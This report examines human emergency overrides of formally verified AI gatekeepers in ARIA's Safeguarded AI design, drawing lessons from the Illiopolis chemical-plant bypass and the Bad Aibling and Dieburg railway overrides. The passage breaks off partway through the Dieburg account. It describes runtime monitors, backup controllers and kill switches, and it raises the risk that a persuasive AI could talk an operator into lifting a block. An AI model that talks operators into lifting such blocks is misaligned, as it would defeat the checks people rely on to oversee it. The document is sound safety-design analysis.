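# Human Emergency Override of Formally Verified AI Gatekeepers

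## What a gatekeeper blocks and what an override changes

In AI safety, a gatekeeper is a system that sits between an AI and the world and allows an action only if a mathematical check shows that it meets a written safety specification. In the strictest version, the check is a proof that a computer can verify line by line, so nobody has to trust the AI that proposed the action. An override is a human decision to allow a blocked action or temporarily suspend the gatekeeper.

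The case for allowing overrides is that an action can be safe even when the gatekeeper has no proof of it, and sometimes the blocked action would have saved lives. But anyone who can approve a blocked action can also approve a dangerous one, and if that happens often enough, safety depends on that person's judgment instead of the proof. So it matters who can override the gatekeeper and who reviews the overrides afterwards. Nobody has run a gatekeeper over a powerful AI for long enough to settle this from experience, so much of the useful evidence comes from chemical plants, railways, airliners and hospitals, which have used cruder devices of the same sort for decades.

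The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, committed £59 million to a programme to build gatekeepers. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the plan. It is a "programme thesis", a document in which an ARIA programme director argues for what the agency should fund.

### The parts of the design

The proofs depend on a world model, a mathematical description of the possible states of the AI's surroundings and how one state leads to another. For a reservoir, the model includes water levels, inflows, the capacity of the river below and the position of every gate. Experts write the model with help from AI assistants, and teams of people then audit it. Dalrymple called these models a "root of trust" for the certification, because a mistake in the model carries into every proof based on it.

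The safety specification is a formal statement of what must not happen in that model, or of how probable it is allowed to be. Formal methods can already establish some facts about how a program's inputs relate to its outputs. A specification in ARIA's sense is more ambitious because it covers things outside the program, such as people and rivers.

Proving that the AI meets the specification is hard, so the design assigns this work to another AI. That AI returns evidence, called a certificate, which a simple, trusted program called a proof checker can check. Finding the evidence may take an enormous search, but checking it takes little computation, much as a sudoku takes longer to solve than to check. The proof checker is itself formally verified. Even an untrustworthy AI can therefore do the search, because a bogus certificate will fail the check.

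The system also has a runtime monitor, which compares incoming sensor data with the proof's assumptions and raises an alarm when they diverge. A backup controller, simpler and more cautious than the main one, takes over when the main one cannot pass verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, a later edition of the thesis that is also numbered 1.1, Dalrymple (2024) wanted a backup with stronger guarantees across a wider variety of situations, and accepted that it would do the job less well.

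### One action from proposal to verdict

Take an invented case. An AI operates the sluices and the spillway of a reservoir above a town. (Water is not a far-fetched choice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from August of that year, listed water and wastewater operations among the possible applications.) On a quiet morning the controller proposes to raise one sluice by twenty centimetres. What follows is roughly this:

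1. The runtime monitor compares the gauge readings with the world model. They agree, so the assumptions behind the proof still hold.
2. The system looks for a certificate showing that, once the sluice has moved, the backup controller will very likely still be able to bring the reservoir back to a safe state.
3. The proof checker goes through the certificate.
4. If the certificate passes, the sluice moves, and the system now also holds a proof that it has a way back from the new position.
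5. If the certificate fails, or if time runs out before there is one, the sluice stays where it is and the backup controller takes over, relying on the proof from the step before.

Dalrymple took this arrangement from existing work on the black-box simplex architecture. The safety argument is a proof by induction. The system starts with a safe way out, and the gatekeeper admits a step only after checking that it leaves one, so the system always has one.

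Dalrymple's main diagram shows a different check. Before anyone switches the controller on, the prover must show that it keeps the chance of an unsafe outcome below some percentage for *every* starting condition in a large family of plausible ones. Emergency overrides belong mostly to action-by-action checking, because the controller is already running when an emergency begins.

Some versions of the design don't require a full proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for a machine-learning organisation, describes a gate that could estimate a bound on the probability of a violation and reject any action whose bound exceeds a threshold. The later edition of the thesis also allows estimates that are only asymptotically correct, meaning that they approach the right answer as computation increases. This may be reasonable given the difficulty of full proofs, but a person facing a refusal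 may then be disputing an estimate that had ten minutes to converge.

### What a proof is a proof about

If the certificate for the sluice passes, the operators know that the action keeps within the specification *in the world model*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, includes this limit in its definition of the field, where the guarantee is that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The model need not be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the setting. The paper also recommends that the model err towards caution by overstating the possible effects of an action where feasible. This is sensible because such a model will seldom give false reassurance, but it will also lead the gate to refuse more actions that would have been fine.

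Operators learn even less from a refusal than from a valid certificate, which at least establishes something about the model. A refusal may mean only that no proof of safety was found, which does not prove that there is any danger.

A gatekeeper produces a wrong block when it refuses an action that would have been the better course. This can happen in four ways.

A gatekeeper may block a safe action because its model is wrong. Suppose engineers dredged a river last summer and nobody updated the model. The model still predicts a flood at a flow the river can now carry, so the gatekeeper refuses a harmless release of water. The prover and the checker have both worked correctly, but someone who remembers the dredging can correctly judge that the release is safe.

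The specification may omit a trade-off, so that the rule doesn't account for something at stake. Faster computers and better gauges don't help in this case, because the model, data and forecast are already accurate.

The prover may not finish in time, which counts as a failed proof in Dalrymple's design. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, granted in *Safeguarded AI* (the revised thesis of May 2026) that a closed-form proof of stability for a neural network running a power grid may not be tractable. Emergencies are likely to make the problem worse, because they push a system into unusual states and leave less time to think about them.

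The sensor data may also be wrong. For example, if driftwood jams the gauge below the dam at a high reading, the gatekeeper evaluates actions as if the river were already full when it is not.

From the control room, these cases all look the same because the sluice doesn't move, but resolving them takes different people. An engineer knows about the dredging, and a technician with a torch can read the river by eye. When the prover has run out of time, somebody has to be willing to act on judgement without a proof, as people did before there were gatekeepers. When the specification has left out a trade-off, somebody needs the authority to decide who bears the harm, and engineering skill doesn't provide that authority.

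An operator would decide much better if the gatekeeper reported why it had refused. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the February call for the software and its interfaces, asks for something similar, that failed verifications yield counterexamples or informative error messages. A counterexample would be a specific run of the model in which someone is harmed, and an operator who saw it could judge whether it was realistic. But the call intends these outputs for AI agents trying to get a controller certified and for people who later revise the models and specifications. It does not consider an operator who has only a few minutes to decide.

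### The spillway

ARIA's own sample specification shows how a block can be wrong with every part in working order. Dalrymple offered it as an illustration of the form such rules could take, not as a rule for a real dam. The probability that somebody comes to harm under the AI's control who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. Slightly simplified, with *v* standing for a person:

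P( for some *v*: Harmed(*v*, AI acts) and not Harmed(*v*, AI does nothing) ) < 10⁻⁴

The probability is taken over everything the model leaves uncertain, such as the rain in the next six hours. Each comparison between the AI acting and not acting holds those unknowns fixed, so both cases face the same storm.

Suppose a storm has nearly filled the reservoir. If the spillway stays closed, water will top the embankment and run into the town, where 2,000 people live. Opening the spillway would instead send the water down a side valley and into a house with four people inside, whom nobody can reach in time. The controller proposes to open the spillway.

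Suppose that, in the model, opening the spillway harms the four people in every scenario. Doing nothing floods the town in 99% of scenarios, and in 30% of all scenarios the water also reaches the house. In the other 70%, the family comes to harm only because the AI acted. The quantity that the rule limits is therefore 0.7, which is 7,000 times the limit, so the gate blocks the AI from opening the spillway.

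That calculation leaves out the 2,000 people in the town. The rule counts the people the AI harms and doesn't subtract the people it saves, so the result would be the same for a town of two million. The result comes from applying the rule correctly, not from an error in the prover or the model.

Small changes in the facts or the wording can reverse the gatekeeper's decision. If doing nothing would also flood the house in all but one of 20,000 scenarios, the gatekeeper allows the opening, because the family comes to harm either way. It also allows the opening if the family left an hour ago and "harmed" means bodily injury. If "harmed" includes losing one's home, the gatekeeper blocks the opening even though the house is empty. An operator who doesn't know the definition, perhaps written years earlier, can't predict what the gatekeeper will do.

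After the refusal, the backup controller takes over. Doing nothing always passes the sample rule, because nobody can be both harmed and unharmed by the same inaction in the same storm. The probability of harming someone whom inaction would have left unharmed is therefore exactly zero. A backup controller that keeps the spillway shut, and releases through the sluices only what the river can carry, complies with the rule even as the town floods. Dalrymple specified in a footnote that the backup need only be verifiably safe, without optimising for or achieving anything else. Under this rule, "safe" means no worse than inaction for any single person, which is a very weak requirement in a flood.

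The gate would get this case right if its specification required it to compare the expected number of people harmed with and without the action. Opening the spillway harms four people, while doing nothing harms about 1,981 on average, if everyone in a flooded town counts as harmed, so the spillway would open at once. But the same rule would let the AI flood a house of four to save five people elsewhere, based on its own forecast and without asking anyone. Many people would want a human to make that decision, and the one-sided rule at least keeps the AI from making it.

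Dalrymple's later edition cites research on measuring degrees of harm and says a specification language should be able to express calculations of regret. Such a language could express a trade-off between the house and the town, but somebody would still have to choose the weights. In 2026, Ammann still gave a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification.

A competent engineer would include the town in a dam's specification, but the clauses protecting the house and the town can then conflict. There may be no action that avoids flooding both, which leaves even the backup controller without a safe action. The induction is meant to prevent this by having the gatekeeper block, hours earlier, any step that would lead to such a situation. But the controller can't control the rain. If more falls than the model allowed for, the guarantee no longer holds, and the gatekeeper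 can't help the people in the control room.

### Four powers that are easy to confuse

The duty engineer at the dam might use any of four powers, which differ in how long they last and what they allow.

The engineer might admit only the one action, which is probably the override most people would picture. The spillway opens, and the gate goes back to checking whatever the controller proposes next. But the guarantee that the backup controller can recover depends on the certificate for the previous step, and this step has none. Once the spillway is open, the reservoir may be in a state from which nobody has proved a safe return is possible. The gate may then reject one action after another until the water has gone down, or the engineer may have to keep overriding it.

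An operator who suspends the gate for an hour lets every proposal through, including the ones she never looks at. This removes the check that made it acceptable to run the controller's proposals, since nobody can assume the controller is trustworthy on its own. ARIA's diagram of the workflow describes the advanced AI that produces the solutions as "unsafe to deploy directly" and requires people to keep it securely boxed.

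Changing the specification is slower and also affects later decisions. In Dalrymple's workflow, specifications and models are kept in a version control system, which records every edit, and people review each change. Suppose the engineer had the rights to add a clause that permits flooding up to five people to save a thousand. The gate would then admit the spillway opening with a valid certificate, and no override would be logged. It would also admit the same trade next year, with a different family in the house and a different engineer on duty. This is closer to making a law than making an exception, and doing it at three in the morning with the water rising seems like the worst of the options.

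Last, she might stop the AI. Companies have been working hardest to build this power. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, OpenAI staff who receive an alarm about a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A Salesforce product can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. Such switches are valuable when the AI is doing something dangerous, but at the dam the danger is that nobody is opening the spillway, and stopping the AI leaves it shut. Stopping an AI prevents it from acting, while overriding its gatekeeper allows an action the gatekeeper had blocked, and an organisation can have an excellent way to do the first with no way to do the second.

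The engineer could also open the spillway by hand, since the gatekeeper checks only the AI's actions. Where manual controls and people who know how to use them remain, they may be better than any override. But ARIA is aiming at places where they might not remain. The goal stated on the programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is to use AI safely in domains that now need a human in the loop, working faster and across larger systems than human teams can manage alone.

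### Who decides in an emergency

ARIA has not said how a human could override a gatekeeper in an emergency. Version 1.1 of Dalrymple's thesis covers topics from the mathematics of modelling languages to game theory between rival AI developers, but it does not provide for an emergency, describe an override, or name a person or office that could authorise one. When verification fails at run time, the backup controller takes over automatically.

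In this design, people make their decisions beforehand. Experts audit the world models, and groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risk and make "go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release, or publication". In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call addressed to social scientists, lawyers and political theorists, offered £3.4 million for work on how stakeholders should do this. It suggested adapting the curves used in nuclear energy and aviation, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, so that a society could state in advance what it will tolerate. The call's appendix also lists "run-time monitoring and interventions" among the jobs of the human interface. This is the closest any of these texts comes to the engineer at the dam, but it does not specify who intervenes or on whose authority.

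These documents are for funding research, so it isn't surprising that they don't cover who would operate an override. A reasonable argument against having any override is that a sufficiently persuasive AI may be able to talk a person into opening the gate. Dalrymple doesn't make that argument or discuss whether there should be an override.

In November 2025 the programme dropped its £18 million machine-learning strand and moved the money to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann gave up on one of the original hopes, that governments and companies would soon agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. She wrote that timely international consensus had "become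 less likely". The programme would instead work on society's resilience, starting with cybersecurity.

Ammann's version keeps the design of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour carries a certificate. She was also more explicit than Dalrymple about what people would have to trust. As machines take over the proving, trust shifts to the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit. She listed as an open question which institutions could keep such systems accountable, auditable and contestable once they are in use. Contestability matters most to anyone in the house below the spillway, or in the town, because it means they can challenge a decision. She did not say who should decide in an emergency either. Without an international agreement on gatekeepers, the operators and regulators of each dam, grid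 or railway will probably settle that question.

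## A chemical plant's emergency bypass: Illiopolis, 2004

Chemical plants have long had to decide who may override an interlock, a device that physically or logically prevents an action while a dangerous condition holds. An interlock is much simpler than a formally verified AI gatekeeper. It involves no formal proof, and its only world model is a sensor reading and a threshold. But it also blocks people's instructions, occasionally including the right one. The owners of a plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, built a way to bypass one interlock in emergencies. On 23 April 2004 an operator used the bypass when there was no emergency, and the explosion that followed killed five people. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), for which investigators interviewed more than 80 employees.

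### Why the plant had a bypass

Formosa Plastics had bought the plant from Borden Chemical in 2002. It made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable and carcinogenic chemical, under pressure in large reactors. When a batch was finished, an operator opened a valve at the bottom of the reactor to send the contents to the next stage. Opening that valve too early could fill the building with vinyl chloride, so an interlock held it shut whenever the reactor pressure was above 10 psi (pounds per square inch).

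The reaction gives off heat, and without enough cooling it can run away. Operators were supposed to respond by cooling the reactor, adding an inhibitor to slow the reaction, and venting pressure by hand. If all of that failed, Borden's procedure was to open the bottom valve and connect the reactor to an empty one, which would give the contents more room and help mix in the inhibitor. But a runaway reactor is well above 10 psi, so the interlock would keep the valve shut during the emergency. Borden therefore provided an emergency air hose with quick-connect fittings. Compressed air moved the valve, so an operator could disconnect it from its controller, attach the hose and open it at any pressure.

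Without the transfer, a runaway reactor would not necessarily have burst, because each reactor had a rupture disk and a relief valve that would have vented vinyl chloride outdoors. The plant would then have had to report the release under federal clean-air rules, and the Board found that Borden had designed the emergency transfer to avoid this. Keeping a carcinogen out of the air is a reasonable aim, but the transfer also gave the plant a quick way to open a pressurised reactor indoors.

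Like the dam's specification, the interlock's rule left out an important case. A better rule might have removed much of the need for a bypass. An emergency transfer sends the contents into another reactor, whereas in the accident they spilled onto the floor through an open drain valve. An interlock that also checked the drain valve could have allowed the transfer and prevented the spill, although it would not have caught every mistake. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, current guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), goes further and advises designers to avoid any scheme in which one hazard requires a valve to be closed and another requires the same valve to be open.

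### The night of 23 April

The operator who used the hose died, so the Board inferred what he most likely did from survivors' testimony and from how investigators found the valves and hoses.

At about 10:30 p.m., every reactor in the main production area was making PVC except D306, which the operator was cleaning. He had washed its walls from the upper level and went downstairs to drain the dirty water. There he turned to the wrong group of four reactors and walked up to D310, which was in the same position in that group as D306 was in its own. Both reactors were labeled. D310 was in the middle of a batch, at roughly 70 psi.

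He opened the drain valve, but the bottom valve would not move. If he believed the reactor above him was full of washing water, he would naturally have concluded that the valve was broken. Nothing on the lower level showed whether a reactor was running, and operators there did not normally carry radios, so he would have had to climb back up the stairs to check. Instead he disconnected the valve's air lines and attached the emergency hose. In this report's terms, this was a mistaken override, because the block was correct. He probably mistook the block for a fault, as railway signallers have in some overrides.

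The valve opened and the reactor emptied into the building, releasing about 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. Workers heard a rumble that some compared to a jet engine. The shift supervisor found gas readings beyond the instrument's range in two areas, then passed a doorway and saw material spraying from the bottom of D310 into foam a foot and a half deep. He climbed to the upper level, where the operators told him that the reactor's pressure was falling fast. He and one operator tried to go down an inside stairwell, but the gas drove them back. He told the operators to open the vents on D310, and was on his way down an outside staircase when the vapour exploded. The Board estimated that the vapour ignited between two and a half and five minutes after the release.

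The explosions killed two operators near the top of the reactor and two on the lower level. A fifth died in hospital two weeks later, and three workers survived serious injuries. The fire burned for two days, and the authorities evacuated about 150 residents.

The people upstairs did not know that someone had used the bypass to open the valve on purpose. The Board concluded that they probably mistook the release for an equipment failure, so they checked the controls and tried to slow the leak by lowering the pressure. By the time the supervisor ordered the venting, the pressure had already dropped to 10 psi. Their mistake was understandable, because the interlock was designed to prevent the bottom valve from opening on a running reactor.

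Knowing about the hose might have persuaded them to leave, though it might not have let them stop the release, since the valve could only be worked from underneath the reactor, where the gas was thickest. They had time to get out, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* (2007), and the board's lead investigator, Lisa Long, said that an evacuation would have saved lives. The secret bypass was one reason they stayed. Others were that the plant had six different procedures for vinyl chloride emergencies, some contradictory, and had not held a drill for a large release in more than ten years.

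### Who controlled the hose

The rules required an operator to get a supervisor's permission before using the bypass, but the permission could be verbal and the supervisor did not have to be present. The hose had no lock, anyone on the lower level could pick it up, and no light or log recorded its use. Managers would therefore probably not have learned of an unauthorised use that did no harm, and they had no way of finding out how often it happened.

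Letting the supervisor authorise the bypass from a distance made sense because he might be at the other end of the plant while a reactor was overheating, and waiting for him to arrive could make the bypass too late to help. Formosa made such delays more likely. Under Borden, each production area had a group leader who knew how to use the bypass and, more importantly, when. Formosa abolished those posts on the day it took over, without formally analysing the effects, and left one shift supervisor responsible for the whole plant. An operator with a stuck valve now had to go and find him, while the hose was much closer.

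A supervisor's approval also gives little protection if the supervisor does not understand the hazard. Four months after Illiopolis, an explosion injured four employees at a plant in Ontario, California, that sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, an explosive gas. A maintenance supervisor had authorised technicians to skip the step that washed the gas out of the chamber. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* (2006) faulted the company for giving him that power without making sure he understood the process.

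### The warnings

In 1992, twelve years before the explosion, Borden engineers reviewing the plant's hazards recommended that nobody defeat any interlock without a supervisor there to approve and witness it. They also recommended replacing the air hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key. Borden adopted neither recommendation. In 1999, reviewers considered an earlier incident in which someone had emptied a running reactor by mistake. They recognised that a repeat could cause fire and injury, but accepted the interlock, written procedures and training as sufficient protection.

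In June 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, went to the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which dispersed without igniting. Managers at Illiopolis heard about the release but decided it didn't apply to their plant, because their valve had an interlock and the one at Baton Rouge didn't. This was a bad argument because the Illiopolis plant also provided a hose for bypassing the interlock.

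In February 2004, an Illiopolis operator used the hose without permission and transferred the contents of a running reactor into a tank, which vented vinyl chloride to the air. Formosa investigated, retrained its operators on the need for approval, and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and they were still discussing it when the plant exploded 22 days after the deadline.

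After the February incident, the company identified the right fix and set a date for it. But it left the old bypass in service while people argued about the new one, and relied only on retraining its workers to prevent a repeat. A padlock on the hose, with the key held by the supervisor, would have been a crude stopgap but could well have been enough.

### Why the interlock didn't count

Engineers often use a method called layer of protection analysis to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an operator goes to the wrong reactor once in every 1,000 cleanings, and the interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed, a disaster should happen once in every 100,000 cleanings.

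The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. AIChE defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop an accident regardless of what started it and what the other layers do. At Illiopolis, an operator who had gone to the wrong reactor would find that the valve didn't open, believe it was broken, and have a hose within reach. If half of the operators in that position used the hose, then even with perfect interlock hardware the disaster would happen about once in 2,000 cleanings, fifty times as often as in the first calculation.

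The Board therefore thought that a proper analysis would not count the interlock as an independent layer, because its bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and untraceable. The rule requiring the supervisor's permission would probably not count either, because the method excludes written procedures, which depend on the same human performance they are meant to back up. Without these two, there would be no qualifying safeguard to prevent a confused operator from opening the valve.

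An AI's gatekeeper starts with an advantage here, because the person deciding on an override need not have made the mistake that the gatekeeper caught. But that person can easily lose this independence by relying on the AI's account of the situation or on the same faulty gauge the AI used. The error behind the bad proposal will then lead to the override as well.

### Better controls, and how one of them failed

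The Board described good practice from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a branch of AIChE, under which a plant should have a formal policy on bypassing interlocks. Its procedures should set a time limit, require someone to monitor the process during the bypass, check that the method is appropriate, and require staff to document the bypass and tell everyone affected. The last requirement is the most relevant to the deaths upstairs. After the explosion, three other Formosa plants began to require a written permit signed by a manager, alternative safeguards during the bypass, and a new evaluation every 24 hours. The Board judged that a policy like this, together with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the accident.

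The physical control seems the more important of the two, because the plant already had a rule against unauthorised use of the bypass. It had reminded operators of the rule in training weeks before the accident, although the surviving records do not show whether the operator on duty that night attended.

Permits are also better suited to maintenance, when there is time to find a manager, than to emergencies. AIChE sensibly recommends caution about issuing bypass permits while a plant is unstable, and warns that time pressure can lead the people who authorise them to approve whatever "seems OK". But a runaway reactor is unstable by definition and leaves little time, so the key that Borden's team proposed in 1992 looks better for that situation, with the paperwork done afterwards. A timer can also help by restoring the interlock if people forget. JOIFF's *Process Safety Beacon*, a safety bulletin,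 describes a refinery that had an accident while an interlock was in manual bypass. Its staff later worked out that a five-minute timed bypass would have been long enough, and put all the untimed switches under keys held by supervisors.

Safeguards that rely on keys can fail too. By May 2005 Formosa had chained the bottom valves of the reactors at its Delaware City plant, with two locks on each. The operator cleaning a reactor held one key and the control room operator held the other, so neither could open a valve alone. One day the control room operator gave the cleaner the second key. The cleaner went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

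The control room operator had broken no rule by giving up the key. Company policy required the handover to take place in the control room so that somebody would always be watching the controls. The policy thus defeated the two-person check by letting one person use both keys. The second key holder had agreed that a reactor needed draining, but never saw which one the cleaner unlocked. Either a second person at the valve or a key that fitted only the reactor being cleaned would have caught the error. The release came a month after Formosa had agreed, in a settlement reported in Claims Journal's *OSHA, Ill. Company Settle Citations Issued Following Explosion that Killed 5* (2005), to audit its other PVC plants for hazards like those at Illiopolis.

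### Defeated guards in ordinary work

Workers often defeat safety devices when there is no emergency. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reported a German survey with 940 responses, in which safety experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), covers a later survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, which asked about machines instead of devices. On average, respondents estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of machines across all sectors and 39.6% in wood and metal companies, so it is hard to say that things have improved. These are estimates from people who chose to answer, so the exact percentages deserve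 little trust, but the pattern is more informative. Half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of the tampering, and the estimated share of machines affected was 33% in companies where managers tolerated it, against 22.9% where they did not. Respondents most often named troubleshooting as the task for which people defeat guards, which is also what the operator at Illiopolis probably thought he was doing. Designers are partly at fault, since Lüken and colleagues found machines with operating modes that nobody could use without defeating the guard.

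## Railway signallers who override the interlocking: Bad Aibling and Dieburg

The operator at Illiopolis probably mistook a working interlock for a stuck valve. Railway signallers have made the same mistake with much better equipment. A railway interlocking blocks any signaller's request that could bring two trains together. It is a closer precedent for an AI gatekeeper than the valve was, because it checks each request against the state of a whole stretch of line. German signallers can override a refusal and send a train through. In February 2016 a signaller at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, did this twice in about two minutes, and twelve people died.

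To send a train out of a station, the signaller presses two buttons, one for the start of the route and one for the end. The interlocking checks that the track is free and that no other route conflicts, locks the points, and waits for any level crossing to close. If every condition holds, the signal clears; otherwise it stays red. On a single track, once the signaller has set a route in one direction, no signal will clear for the other direction until the train has left the line.

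Interlocking logic has fixed rules and a finite number of states, so it suits formal verification far better than a reservoir does. *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2018* (2018), a volume of conference papers, includes one on future uses of formal methods in railways. Bad Aibling had a Siemens relay interlocking from 1977, according to *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), the report of Germany's federal rail accident investigators, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung. Engineers had assured its safety by checking and approving the circuit plans. The interlocking at Dieburg, in Hesse, where a signaller's mistake led to another collision in 2022, was computer-based. Both interlockings correctly detected the danger, so a proof of their logic would not have prevented either accident.

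### The substitute signal

When equipment fails, a signal may stay red with nothing in the way. Drivers used to need a written order to pass it, but in Germany the signaller can instead light the substitute signal, Zs 1, which shows three white lights or a flashing white one. In 2016 the driver could then carry on with no significant speed restriction, and the signaller alone vouched for everything the interlocking would normally have checked.

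*Das Ersatzsignal* (Pachl, 2018), by Jörn Pachl, a professor of railway operations at the Technical University of Braunschweig, traces this power to Berlin's suburban railway in the late 1920s, where trains ran so often that written orders took too long. Platform staff worked the substitute signal after checking by eye that the platform track was empty, and at first railways used it almost only for trains entering stations. In 1943 the transport ministry ordered that it should work even when the interlocking had not secured the route. In 1948 the railway administration in the British and American occupation zones allowed it at nearly every main signal, to speed up traffic. Each change made sense under the pressure of the time, but the 1948 order was still part of Deutsche Bahn's rules for older installations seventy years later.

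Each use advances a counter, and the signaller must log it. This is much better than the chemical plant's hose, which left no trace. The investigators found twelve uses at Bad Aibling in the three months up to the accident, two of them for the train that crashed. The other ten had plausible explanations, so there is no sign that the signaller or his colleagues had come to use it routinely.

The log is weaker evidence than it looks. The signaller wrote the entries for the accident afterwards, from memory, when his supervisor told him to. The counter could show that somebody had used the signal, but the times came from the signaller, whose decision was in question.

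### Bad Aibling, 9 February 2016

The signaller controlled three stations from one panel. That morning an eastbound train from Munich and a westbound train from Rosenheim were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, the station east of Bad Aibling, at about 6:45. Only one track connects the two stations.

By 6:38 he had set a route for the westbound train through Kolbermoor and out onto the single track. He seems to have believed that the trains would pass at Bad Aibling. He then realised that they were due to pass at Kolbermoor, and changed the eastbound train's platform track to match. But he had forgotten, or never properly taken in, that the westbound train already had a clear signal. When he tried to clear the signal for the eastbound train, the interlocking blocked the command.

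The signaller had several minutes to respond correctly, because the westbound train was standing at Kolbermoor until 6:45. He could have told its driver to stay there, put its signal back to red and cancelled the route. The eastbound signal would then have cleared normally.

Instead, the signaller saw a lamp on the panel and concluded that the line equipment had failed to release after an earlier train. He tried to release it by pressing an auxiliary button together with the button for the eastbound signal on the line, but nothing happened. Using the westbound signal's button would have broken the rules just as badly, but the release would have worked, the signal at Kolbermoor would have gone back to red, and everyone would probably have survived.

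He then turned to the substitute signal. The train recorders and radio logs give the rest:

- 6:43:38: the eastbound train leaves Bad Aibling on a substitute signal.
- 6:45:02: the westbound train leaves Kolbermoor on an ordinary clear signal.
- 6:45:41: the eastbound train leaves an intermediate stop, on a second substitute signal.
- 6:46:20: the signaller makes his first emergency call.
- 6:46:56: the trains collide.

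Before using the substitute signal, the signaller was supposed to check that the line was clear. He appears to have relied on a test in which the panel lights up a free section. The rules forbade this test while the line was locked for a train, and on part of the route the panel lit only some of the section.

The track ahead of the eastbound train was empty when the signaller first used the signal, so a careful look at it would have strengthened his mistaken belief. The danger came from another train that had permission to enter but hadn't yet left. The investigators pointed out that he would have had to do a clearance check for a journey that had not taken place. The rule against sending a train towards one with prior permission appeared only in the rulebook's definition of a technical term. Someone checking an AI gatekeeper's refusal could be misled in the same way if the gate is blocking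 an action because of something it has already allowed elsewhere. The operator would need to see those permissions as well as the current state of the world.

When the signaller realised what he had done, he made an emergency call. His radio handset had one emergency function for trains and another for track workers and neighbouring signallers, and he chose the second. He then repeated the call in the same way, but the trains had already collided. The final report found that the drivers could have prevented the collision if the first call had reached them. If both trains were doing 100 km/h, they were about two kilometres apart when he started that call, and each could stop in about 300 metres. BBC's *Germany train crash*, an explainer published soon after the accident, had reported investigators as saying that the calls came too late.

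He had never had to make a real emergency call before. In his yearly practice he had made the call to trains but had probably only talked through the other one.

### The phone and the panel

The signaller had been playing an online game on his phone, which the rules forbade. An expert at his trial calculated that he had been actively playing for about 22 of the 31 minutes before he stopped at 6:40:47. He used the substitute signal after that, but the expert thought the effects on his attention would have lasted for some time. Researchers at Braunschweig, whom the investigators had commissioned to study the human factors, agreed that the game contributed directly to his confusion about where the trains would pass. The investigators could not determine whether he would have forgotten the westbound train if he had not been playing.

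Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, criticised the trial for focusing one-sidedly on the phone. He wrote that the court gave little weight to why none of the safety barriers had let the signaller discover his error. Pachl belongs to the institute that did the human-factors study, so his opinion is not wholly independent, but he seems to be right. Although distraction explains the signaller's first mistake well, it is a poor explanation for why nothing corrected it in the six minutes after he put the phone down.

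The panel was part of the reason. When the signaller set a route, the track diagram lit up yellow for the line west of Bad Aibling but stayed dark for the line to Kolbermoor. The only indication near the buttons he was using was a square lamp that looked the same whichever direction the train was coming from. A 1984 directive had called for older installations like this one to get a direction control with indicator arrows, as far as funds allowed, but Bad Aibling still didn't have one 32 years later. With one, he would have had to change the line's direction deliberately, and an arrow would have shown him which way it was set.

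The rules were also hard to use. The instructions for a blocked line were spread over several documents, and the local handbook gave contradictory names for the equipment, although the name determined which procedure applied. More seriously, the rulebook covered what to do about a fault but not how to find out whether there was one. The interlocking didn't show why it had refused either, so the signaller had to work out the reason from the lamps.

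The signaller's workload that morning was only about half of what he could have handled. Pachl thinks boredom makes signallers lose concentration, and that giving them enough work will help more than banning phones. This is a problem for anyone planning to have a person supervise a gatekeeper, because the better the gatekeeper works, the less the supervisor has to do until an emergency.

### Dieburg, 19 May 2022

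Three freight trains were travelling in the same direction on the line from Babenhausen to Dieburg. The official investigation, *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2023), traced the accident to a display that shows signallers the number of the train in each section of track. The display is a convenience and does not meet the standards for safety equipment.

At 2:52 a.m. the signaller at Babenhausen cancelled a route for the middle train, which had not moved. The software treated the train as having left and wrote its number over that of the lead train, which was on the line. He restored the middle train's number at his station but forgot to restore the lead train's, so the lead train went on towards Dieburg without a number. Later he deleted the blank entry the lead train had produced in a section belonging to his colleague at Dieburg.

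The Dieburg signaller therefore saw an occupied section with no train number in it. The axle counters, which count wheels into and out of a section, were correct, but at 3:11 he assumed they had failed.

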